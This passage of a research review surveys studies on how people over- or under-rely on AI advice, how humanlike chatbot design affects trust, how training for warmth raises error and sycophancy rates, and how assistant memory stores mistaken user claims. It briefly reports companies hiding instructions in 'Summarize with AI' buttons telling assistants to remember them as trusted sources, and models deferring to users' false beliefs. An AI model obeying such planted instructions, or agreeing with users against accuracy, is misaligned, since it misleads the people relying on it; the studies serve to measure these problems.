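The trial gives much less evidence on whether doctors deferred to the chatbot when it was wrong. A doctor can accept a suggested diagnosis and write it down in a few words of their own. If the suggestion is correct, the note will look as if the doctor had worked out the diagnosis independently. If 5% of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis and doctors accepted half of those, only about 14 of the 576 notes from consultations with the chatbot would be affected. A program that sorts notes by their general character would probably miss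 them.

When doctors had written something, their notes nearly always agreed with the chatbot. A panel found agreement in 66% to 71% of cases and disagreement in 3% to 6%, depending on whether it compared histories, diagnoses or tests. In the rest, the doctor had left that part of the note blank. The agreement could mean that the doctors deferred to the chatbot, or that both were usually right. Of the 111 doctors, 72 called the chatbot useful, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features, so most of the doctors probably paid some attention to its suggestions.

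Still, doctors in a clinic may really be less easily misled. A specialist with a real patient can get evidence that doesn't come from the AI by asking another question, pressing on the abdomen or looking at the rash, whereas someone diagnosing a written case has only the text and the AI's opinion of it. The specialist is also responsible for what happens next. However, these consultations were more than a minute shorter when there was a report, which left less time for the doctor's own questions.

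Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' reports, but they could borrow the method that Cusacovich and colleagues used with simulated patients. Every patient would talk to the chatbot, but the doctor would see the chatbot's report for only half of them. Once later tests had established each patient's diagnosis, the researchers could identify the mistaken reports and compare how often doctors made the same mistakes with and without reading them.

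## Studies in which people rely on AI too little

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 would have done better by copying its answers. Psychologists found this kind of underreliance long before chatbots existed, usually with simple statistical formulas. A 2000 review of 136 studies found that such formulas were on average 10% more accurate than human forecasters, but people often preferred the humans.

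### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies to find out why people choose human forecasts over a statistical model's. Participants predicted how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In four of the studies, some participants first saw the model's forecasts and the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether to bet a bonus on the model's forecasts or on a human's, either their own or another participant's.

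People who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who hadn't, although it was more accurate than the humans in every study. The humans' average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and nearly twice as large in forecasts about airline passengers. People who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while confidence in the human fell in only one study after people saw the human's larger mistakes.

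This result became known as algorithm aversion, although the studies didn't find a general dislike of algorithms. People who hadn't seen the model make mistakes were often happy to use it. Participants also had to choose between using the model's forecasts for every student and using none of them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Some of the aversion may therefore have been reluctance to give up control.

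### Preferring an algorithm to a person

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only its label. Participants made an estimate, received advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or other people, and made a final estimate. The researchers then calculated

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

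In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then revised their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's, and 30% when the same advice was labelled as other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163, for example, would move 45% of the way by settling on 152. The algorithm label also increased reliance on advice when people predicted the popularity of songs (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%). However, 119 researchers asked to predict the result for romantic attraction expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

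In another experiment, which used the airline task without any record of past performance, 88% of people chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. The exception was a group of 70 US national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

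People can prefer algorithms to human advisers and still rely on the algorithms too little. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that an algorithm's estimate was based on the estimates of 314 others. A person's own guess should add little to 314 others, so people should have given the algorithm's estimate a weight of nearly 1, which means adopting it almost entirely. They gave it 0.34. They gave a single stranger's estimate 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been best, so they underused the algorithm's advice by much more than the stranger's.

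The preference for algorithms isn't universal either. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't.

### Less effort and too little trust

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people relied too little on an LLM. They asked 1,501 people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct judgement and saw the right answer after every judgement.

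People got 73.5% right, about what GPT-4o would have scored alone (73.3%), but people and the model had different strengths. When GPT-4o put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, people got 62% right. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had just followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

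It may seem odd that people would both leave more of the work to the AI and trust it too little. But effort determines how much evidence a person collects, while underreliance depends on how they weigh it. With a simple model of how people combine evidence, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants' judgements followed roughly this rule:

final odds = (AI's odds)^0.8 × (odds from own evidence)^1.6

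If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources of evidence are independent, both exponents should be 1. Suppose the AI rates a statement as 90% likely to be true (odds of 9 to 1), but the evidence from a quick search, taken alone, would make it 20% likely (1 to 4). The correct odds are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Under the estimated rule they are about 0.63 to 1, or 39%, so the participant wrongly concludes that the statement is probably false. The participant searched only briefly because the AI seemed sure, but then gave the results far too much weight.

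Overconfidence was especially high among people who said they used no outside source. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers calculate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's underestimate of the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points. They hadn't preregistered this part of the analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

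The reduced effort did much less harm. In a second stage, participants judged some statements with the AI's estimates and others without. Seeing the estimates saved them about 4 seconds per statement and barely affected the quality of their own evidence, except on statements that the AI rated false with high confidence. Overall, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. Under the checking inequality, people should also spend less time when an error is unlikely, so the drop in effort alone isn't evidence of complacency.

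### Radiologists who count evidence twice

Professionals can underuse AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' assessments closer to the AI's but didn't make those assessments more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when it was uncertain.

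On the same scale as before, the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88, which is nearly right, and the AI's evidence only 0.26. Alex Moehring, who worked on both experiments, suggests in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that radiologists have learned from long practice how far to trust their own reading. That is plausible, but the experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so they can't show that professional experience accounts for the difference.

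Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why its uncertain predictions did harm, because moving an estimate slightly in the right direction still improves it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the chance at 30% and the AI to put it at 40%. If the AI's prediction reflects nothing beyond that shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing from it and should stay at 30%. But 40% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as independent counts it as further evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises to 43%, which is higher than either original estimate.

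These radiologists relied on the AI too little overall, but too much in cases where it added no useful information. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who often accepted wrong mammogram ratings, may have been similar.

### Advice that confirms an opinion

People may also follow advice selectively. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Dutch police officers used a mock system that predicted crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers might catch some of a system's errors, but they would also be slow to accept corrections to their own mistakes.

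Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In a second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

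Those two studies tested ordinary citizens. In a third, 1,345 civil servants also showed no special deference to the algorithm, but they didn't follow it selectively either. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made the civil servants more alert to bias. These results don't rule out overreliance, because people who follow an algorithm and an expert equally often when both contradict good evidence may be relying on both too much.

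Familiarity with AI may also affect how much people rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 people in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. People who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, so the pattern doesn't show that teaching people about AI would change how they use it.

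### When two judges are worse than one

A person who rejects an AI's good advice and accepts its bad advice may do worse than the AI alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on this question, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining a person with an AI tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was. According to *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), most of the experiments did not find complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

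The theorem suggests that psychology is only part of the problem. Suppose a person and an AI each give calibrated probabilities, and a fixed rule turns each pair of probabilities into a verdict. Unless the rule practically always follows the same one of them, in some situations it does worse than both. This is because, as with the radiologist's shadow, the right response to estimates of 30% and 40% depends on whether they rest on the same evidence, which can't be determined from the numbers alone.

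One way around under-reliance is to divide the cases between the AI and people. When Agarwal and colleagues let GPT-4o decide the statements it was confident about and had people decide the rest, accuracy was 74.9%, higher than for the AI alone or for people who saw its estimates and decided everything. Accuracy was still 74.7% when people couldn't see the AI's estimates, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the work. The drawback is that nobody checks the AI's confident errors.

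Underreliance also becomes more expensive as AI improves. The researchers calculated what would happen if people responded in the same way to estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, with web search:

| AI system | AI alone | People who see its estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% |

People would go from slightly improving the AI's results to making them worse. In practice, they might defer more to a model they knew was better. The scores are also approximate. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

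### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement is arithmetic. Suppose someone follows 80% of an AI's answers, whether they are right or wrong:

| AI's accuracy | Wrong answers followed, per 100 answers | Right answers rejected, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 10 |
| 80% | 16 | 16 |
| 95% | 4 | 19 |

The same person can mostly rely too much on an AI when an experimenter makes half its answers wrong, and mostly rely too little on it when it is accurate. People who often follow chatbots that experimenters have rigged may therefore still rely too little on good systems.

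Seeing how an adviser performs also affects whether people trust it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned away from a better forecaster after seeing its results, but in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people trust a consistently accurate adviser more. We suspect the type of answer explains the difference. A forecast that a student will finish in the 60th percentile is nearly always at least slightly wrong, so even a good model seems to keep making mistakes, whereas a good adviser on two-choice questions is usually right. An experimenter could test this by having the same model predict either students' exact percentiles or only whether each student will finish in the top half.

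It's unclear whether people rely less on AI advice when they answer first. Logg and colleagues' participants made an estimate before seeing the advice and moved less than halfway towards it, while Shaw and Nave's participants didn't have to answer first and adopted most of what the chatbot told them. But the fact-checkers saw the AI's estimate from the start and still gave their own evidence too much weight. In the radiology experiment, only some participants always assessed X-rays alone before seeing the AI's prediction, and the researchers found no sign that this affected the quality of diagnosis.

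There is firmer evidence that the difficulty of checking matters, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied it within their maze experiments and found less overreliance when explanations were easier to check. But it is only a conjecture that this difficulty explains differences between experiments. The fact-checkers reported using outside sources for 64% of statements, so they often had evidence of their own to overrate, whereas Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. The fact-checkers' AI also gave only a number, while Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, an experimenter could give people the same AI judgements either as percentages or as written arguments, and let only half of each group search the web.

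## Experiments on humanlike AI and trust

Critics of humanlike design worry that people will be less careful with a chatbot that calls itself Alex, praises the question and adds an emoji than with one that gives a bare answer. To support that worry, an experiment has to show that a humanlike cue makes people accept more wrong claims. Many experiments show only that the cue makes the system seem more human, or that people then say they trust it more. According to *Personality over Precision* (2025), earlier research linked human-likeness to trust and acceptance but did not establish how these lead to overtrust.

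B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass reported in 1997 that people who had received useful help from a computer later did more work for that computer than for a different one. They were returning a favour to a machine, as Nass's theory of automatic social rules predicts. But people can return a favour to a computer without believing what it displays, so the result doesn't show that they trusted its output.

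### More human but not more trusted

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. In the first of two experiments, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language, on everyday topics such as food. About 68% rated it as humanlike and 75% as conscious. When participants described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More of them mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). People may rate a chatbot as conscious on a form without having thought about consciousness during the chat.

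The second experiment, with 400 people in each of six countries, changed these features. The chatbot with the humanlike style had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied the speed and length of its replies. The more sociable chatbot showed more warmth and empathy and asked more follow-up questions. Participants rated a chatbot with both sets of changes 0.39 points higher on a 5-point scale of human-likeness than one with neither, but they did not find it significantly more competent or intelligent.

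To measure trust, the researchers gave each person 100 points, worth $2.50, and let them send any number to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI then decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly as much to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one (p = .97). With nearly 1,200 people in that comparison, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.11 standard deviations in either direction.

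This null result is precise but narrow, because the game measures only whether people expect the AI to be generous. Someone might expect that and still doubt what a chatbot says about food. The least humanlike version was also still GPT-4o, which most people in the first experiment had found humanlike without any changes, so a larger contrast might have had a larger effect.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture. In Brazil, humanlike design made people write more, see the AI more as a friend, want to use it again and say they trusted it more. In Japan, a chatbot with the humanlike style but without the extra sociability lowered stated trust and the wish to use it again. We would treat the country results as leads to follow up, because the analysis was exploratory and each version had only about 100 users per country. With six countries,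 three humanlike versions and several outcomes, some differences would appear by chance.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested whether human cues affect trust in a chatbot that gives financial advice. They had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was called David or a code number, and wrote in a human or a mechanical style. On a 7-point scale, the human writing style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points and the human photo by 0.20, while the name made no difference. The version with all three human cues scored 0.57 points higher than the version with none. However, no cue or combination had a significant effect on trust.

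The paper nevertheless concludes that anthropomorphism lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. It bases this on correlations. Whichever version people had used, those who found the adviser more human also trusted it more. But people who liked the advice may have rated the adviser higher on both, and some people give high ratings to everything. People who found the adviser more human also thought its recommendation slightly *riskier* (a correlation of .10).

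The predicted effect is very small. Among people who knew little about finance, each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.093 points less perceived risk through trust in the adviser's competence. The most humanlike adviser scored 0.57 points higher on perceived human-likeness than the most machinelike one. If this link were causal, replacing the most machinelike adviser with the most humanlike one would therefore lower perceived risk through trust by about 0.05 points on a 7-point scale. The participants also never had to decide whether to invest.

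### Warmth, competence and voice

In both experiments, the cues made the chatbot seem more human without making people trust it more. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They had 115 people, mostly of student age, each complete 18 exchanges with a chatbot about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for half of the participants, and two kinds of empathy, sharing the user's feelings and understanding them, for the other half. Participants rated the chatbot on 7-point scales after every two exchanges.

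| Trait raised from its lowest to its highest level | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | not significant | +2.31 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +0.49 | not significant |
| Understanding the user's feelings | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but had no clear effect on how human the chatbot seemed. This fits *Personalized to Persuade*, in which only trust in an assistant's competence predicted reliance on its advice. It would also explain why a name and a few emojis had so little effect on trust in the larger experiments, where they didn't make the chatbot seem more competent.

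Warmth did raise trust here, and there are two likely reasons for the difference. First, each participant encountered nine versions of the chatbot, from cold to effusive, so the contrast was hard to miss. Second, most of the increase came between the lowest and middle levels of warmth. The highest level added almost nothing, so coldness may reduce trust more than effusiveness raises it. The chatbot seemed more human, but not more trustworthy, in conversations on personal subjects than in those on biology or history.

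Voice may have a stronger effect than written warmth. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested 1,530 US adults aged 18 to 78 with a simulated LLM. It answered in text alone or in both text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "The system". Participants judged it more humanlike, and its answers more accurate, when it also spoke. The pronoun had no consistent effect, which matters to designers because banning "I" is one of the simplest ways to try to make a chatbot less humanlike.

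The youngest adults gave the system the lowest ratings for human-likeness, trust and accuracy, but speech affected all the generations about equally. Baby Boomers would be more likely to check answers about medication and illness, and Gen Z to check answers about cooking. People may check the subjects on which a mistake would matter most to them, as the checking inequality predicts.

Ratings averaged over all answers can't show whether speech also made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to *The Decision to Verify*, a 2024 study of written conversation by Anderl and colleagues found that people considered information more credible in a conversation than as static text, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies in it. But a conversation differs from an encyclopedia page in many ways besides seeming human, so seeming human may not explain the result.

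### What people attribute to the system

In a 2025 study, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked 410 people which mental capacities an LLM has, then gave them a decision task in which they could revise their answers after seeing an LLM's advice. People who thought the LLM more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who thought it more capable of experiences such as emotions followed it slightly less.

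Feelings may make an adviser seem fallible, or people may see feelings as irrelevant to the task. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so the people who held them may also have differed in other ways.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people watched a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Among the 470 participants, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to LLMs than the other groups did, and the result held in a second experiment with 604 people nine months later. The machine and tool videos didn't change those attributions, but they influenced other attitudes, including trust in LLM output.

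The second experiment also measured how far people relied on an LLM's answers when looking up facts. The machine video made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers, even though it didn't change their beliefs about LLM minds. The video explained how an LLM produces text, which may have prompted people to read more critically. Chen and colleagues describe the effects on reliance as nuanced. An inconsistent answer is also easier to catch than a consistent false one, because the reader doesn't need another source to spot the problem.

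### Drivers who answered the phone

Most of these studies took place online with invented tasks. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, instead ran a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, where a voice chatbot called drivers to offer them jobs. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot, the response rate fell by about 11%. When it used interjections and filler words, drivers were more likely to respond, talked for longer and were more inclined to accept the job. These improvements ranged from 5.6% to 26.9% and partly offset the negative effect of disclosure.

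The drivers were making decisions about their own work, so this is the best evidence that humanlike speech changes behaviour outside the laboratory. It doesn't show that the drivers became careless, since a driver who stays on the line because the caller says "um" may hear about a good job he would otherwise have missed. Xu and colleagues think the filler words probably increased trust, but they may also have made the call easier to follow, or led some drivers to think a person was calling. To find out whether drivers accepted more bad offers, researchers would need a record of which offers contained mistakes.

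### When the answer is wrong

*The Decision to Verify* also tests directly whether warmth makes people accept wrong answers. In this experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong for three of the six. Some participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emotional words and emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

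Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = .03). The fitted model implies that an average participant would agree with about 53% of the warm chatbot's wrong answers, compared with about 35% of the neutral one's. This estimate is very uncertain. If the neutral figure is 35%, the 95% confidence interval for the warm chatbot runs from hardly any effect (37%) to a very large one (68%).

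Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, not worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers stress that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong, because the effect was statistically significant only then, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large (odds 1.9 times as high, p = .057). Warmth might even benefit users of an assistant that is right 95% of the time.

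This may be partly why the warm chatbot didn't significantly lower accuracy. Another reason is that each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. In that case, following the chatbot would not have lowered their accuracy.

There are further reasons to be careful with the result. It comes from the only one of the paper's nine statistical models in which warmth reached significance. The models also adjust for things that warmth could have changed, such as how difficult people thought the question was for the chatbot. Agreeing with a "wrong" answer also didn't always mean failing to check it. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The official answer was 2009, but the researchers acknowledge that sources disagree and that a different reading of the question gives 2000,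 the chatbot's supposedly wrong answer.

In the browser records, warmth had no significant effect on whether participants opened an outside source. But the estimate is so imprecise that warmth could have cut the odds of opening an ordinary website by 90% or tripled them. This is because only 54 of the 199 participants varied their behavior between questions. Of the rest, 82 opened an ordinary website for every question and 63 never did.

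However, people with more general trust in chatbots were much less likely to check answers by opening an ordinary website. Pyae's survey, by contrast, found almost no relation between trust and self-reported checking. Browser records measure behaviour better than self-reports, but these records cover only people willing to install tracking software, and most potential participants dropped out when they learned about it. A person's usual trust in chatbots may therefore predict checking even if a few friendly phrases don't change it.

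Humanlike language can also reduce reliance. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an LLM's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". The phrase sounds human, but it is also a sign that the answer may be wrong. An experiment that compared only humanlike and machinelike language would miss the effect of this uncertainty, since "I'm certain" sounds just as human.

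Together, these experiments are weak evidence that warmth makes people accept more wrong answers, and none shows that it makes people check less. The effect on acceptance could be large, but the only estimate of its size comes from 199 people. The evidence that humanlike cues make a system *seem* more human is much stronger and comes from thousands of people, but designers and regulators shouldn't treat it as evidence that people accept more wrong answers.

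### Warmer models make more mistakes

In those experiments, the researchers kept the content the same and changed only how it was presented. But when companies make a chatbot friendlier, they may also change what it says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 of the replies to be warmer without changing their facts, and trained five language models on the rewritten replies. They then compared each warm model with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

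On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. This was a substantial increase, since the originals' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points.) The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a company that relied on those tests might not notice the problem.

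When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the models' accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, so training itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. One possible explanation is that people who write warmly tend to avoid contradicting each other, and the models learn both habits together.

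If warmth makes a model wrong more often and its users more likely to agree, the two effects multiply. Suppose a neutral model gets 12 answers in 100 wrong, and combine the 7.4-point increase with the acceptance rates of 35% and 53% from *The Decision to Verify*:

| Model | Wrong answers per 100 | Accepted if users accept 35% | Accepted if users accept 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
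| Warm | 19.4 | 6.8 | 10.3 |

Users of the warm model would accept about two and a half times as many wrong answers as users of the neutral one. The 53% may well be too high, but even if warmth had no effect on users, they would accept 6.8 wrong answers from the warm model, compared with 4.2 from the neutral one. The table shows only how the two effects could combine, because no experiment has measured them together and the acceptance rates come from difficult questions on which the chatbot was wrong half the time.

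The gap in accuracy between the warm models and the originals widened when users stated a mistaken belief. Warm models were then wrong 11 points more often than the originals, compared with 6.8 points when the message contained neither a mistaken belief nor an emotion. When it contained both, the gap was 12.1 points. A tenant might write, "I'm so stressed about moving. I think I only have to give 30 days' notice." A warm model is then especially likely to agree, and because its answer matches what the tenant already believed, the reply would give them no reason to check the lease.

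## What an assistant remembers and what its user remembers

A tenant might mistakenly tell an assistant, "I think I only have to give 30 days' notice". The assistant may store this as "User's lease requires 30 days' notice" and repeat it months later, when it looks like something the assistant looked up. By then the tenant may also have forgotten where the figure came from.

### How a remark becomes a stored fact

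In a typical assistant memory system, a language model extracts short statements about the user from a conversation, and the system stores them. When the user sends a new message, the system retrieves the statements that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input along with the message, usually out of the user's sight. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), many current assistants use a simpler design, which adds all the stored statements to the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation.

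Errors can enter at every step. Extraction discards most of the conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested Mem0, a commercial system, on conversations of up to eight messages about moral questions. It kept an average of 1.3 statements, or roughly 35 words, from each, so a phrase like "I think" is easily lost. Extraction can also add things the user didn't say. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked ChatGPT for "bands like Nirvana", which it stored as "User likes Nirvana". In Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), ChatGPT recorded passing questions about symptoms as lasting conditions, such as "a persistent dry cough".

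A statement can also become false after the system stores it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, acknowledges that saved memories tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect. The new version revises them over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". But if the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the revision could replace an outdated plan with a record of a trip that never happened.

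Other people can also tamper with an assistant's memory. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), Microsoft researchers found 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons that carried hidden instructions, such as telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the stored statements that closely resembled the user's question. Under the strictest setting, models wrongly deferred to a stored belief 14% of the time, down from 88%, but they failed to make full use of a helpful memory 97% of the time, up from 20%. A system could therefore retrieve the tenant's guess from March and miss a correction from April.

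Users can look up some of this. ChatGPT has a page that summarises what it remembers, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a feature that shows which stored information shaped an answer and lets the user edit that information. But users may not know when something new has been stored. When Zaman and Hoque tested an earlier version themselves, the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear. Reading the stored entries may not help much either, because an entry such as "User's lease requires 30 days' notice" reads the same whether the tenant copied it from the lease or guessed.

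### What ChatGPT had stored

Dash and colleagues analysed the ChatGPT records of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under EU privacy law and donated it. Records from 65 of them contained 2,050 memories. The researchers searched the message that triggered each memory for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that". Only 84 of the messages (4%) contained an explicit request to remember something, so ChatGPT created the other 96% of the memories without one.

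A keyword search can miss requests that are worded differently, but Zaman and Hoque found almost the same share using a search that also allowed for misspellings and covered several languages. In their data from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, ChatGPT had created 95% of 7,051 memories without an explicit request. Both studies cover the older system, which wrote memories during a conversation. The newer system builds its memory in the background, so explicit requests probably account for even less of it.

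Few people would want to dictate every preference, so storing facts automatically isn't a fault in itself. But a user who didn't ask the assistant to remember something has no particular reason to look for a mistake, whereas one who did ask knows that an entry exists and roughly what it should contain.

Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the users' own words supported each memory. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The 65 users had about 32 memories each, so on average about three memories per user had weak support or none. The true number may be lower, because some users had uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

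The paper's more favourable headline figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, is based on shared wording. By that measure, "User's lease requires 30 days' notice" would look well grounded in "I doubt that my lease requires 30 days' notice". Even perfect support would show only that the user had said something, as the tenant did about the 30 days, not that it was true.

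### Which errors users notice

For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, who saw its memory as more machine-like than a person's, in that it was detailed, accurate, unemotional and did not forget. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had stored about them, so they had apparently formed this view without knowing much about what was in the memory. Twenty interviews can't show how common the view is, but anyone who holds it will think errors unlikely and see little point in checking a claim that begins "as you mentioned in March".

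People who use AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship, romance or role-play, do report errors. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users about memory. One said the AI still brought up a cold from weeks earlier. Another had moved a story forward two years, in which time a character's grades had improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. A third had to correct a romantic past the AI invented for a character ("That episode does not exist"). A fourth said an assistant had put personal academic details into material about someone else, and reported trouble of some kind every three or four days.

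These users could catch the errors because they already knew the truth, such as whether they still had a cold or what happened in a story they had written. The tenant, however, has to open the drawer to find out the notice period. People also can't report errors they didn't notice, so interviews don't show what share of errors users catch.

An experiment could measure that share by planting false entries in the memories of consenting users' assistants. Some would contradict things the users know offhand, and others would concern things they would have to look up. We found no such experiment, but we searched only one archive of research papers. The closest match, *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), studies false memories in AI agents. In one case, an agent followed a misleading memory and answered 122, even though it had identified 61 as the correct answer.

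### Do models repeat their users' mistakes?

The model might catch a wrong memory entry that the user misses. Several groups have tested this by giving models a user's mistaken belief as a memory and then asking a neutral question. They call it sycophancy when the model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave three models invented user remarks, such as one from a user whose school had taught that the Great Wall is visible from space. The remarks lowered the accuracy of all three models, with the largest fall in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56.1% to 40.2%. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly agreeable answers, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

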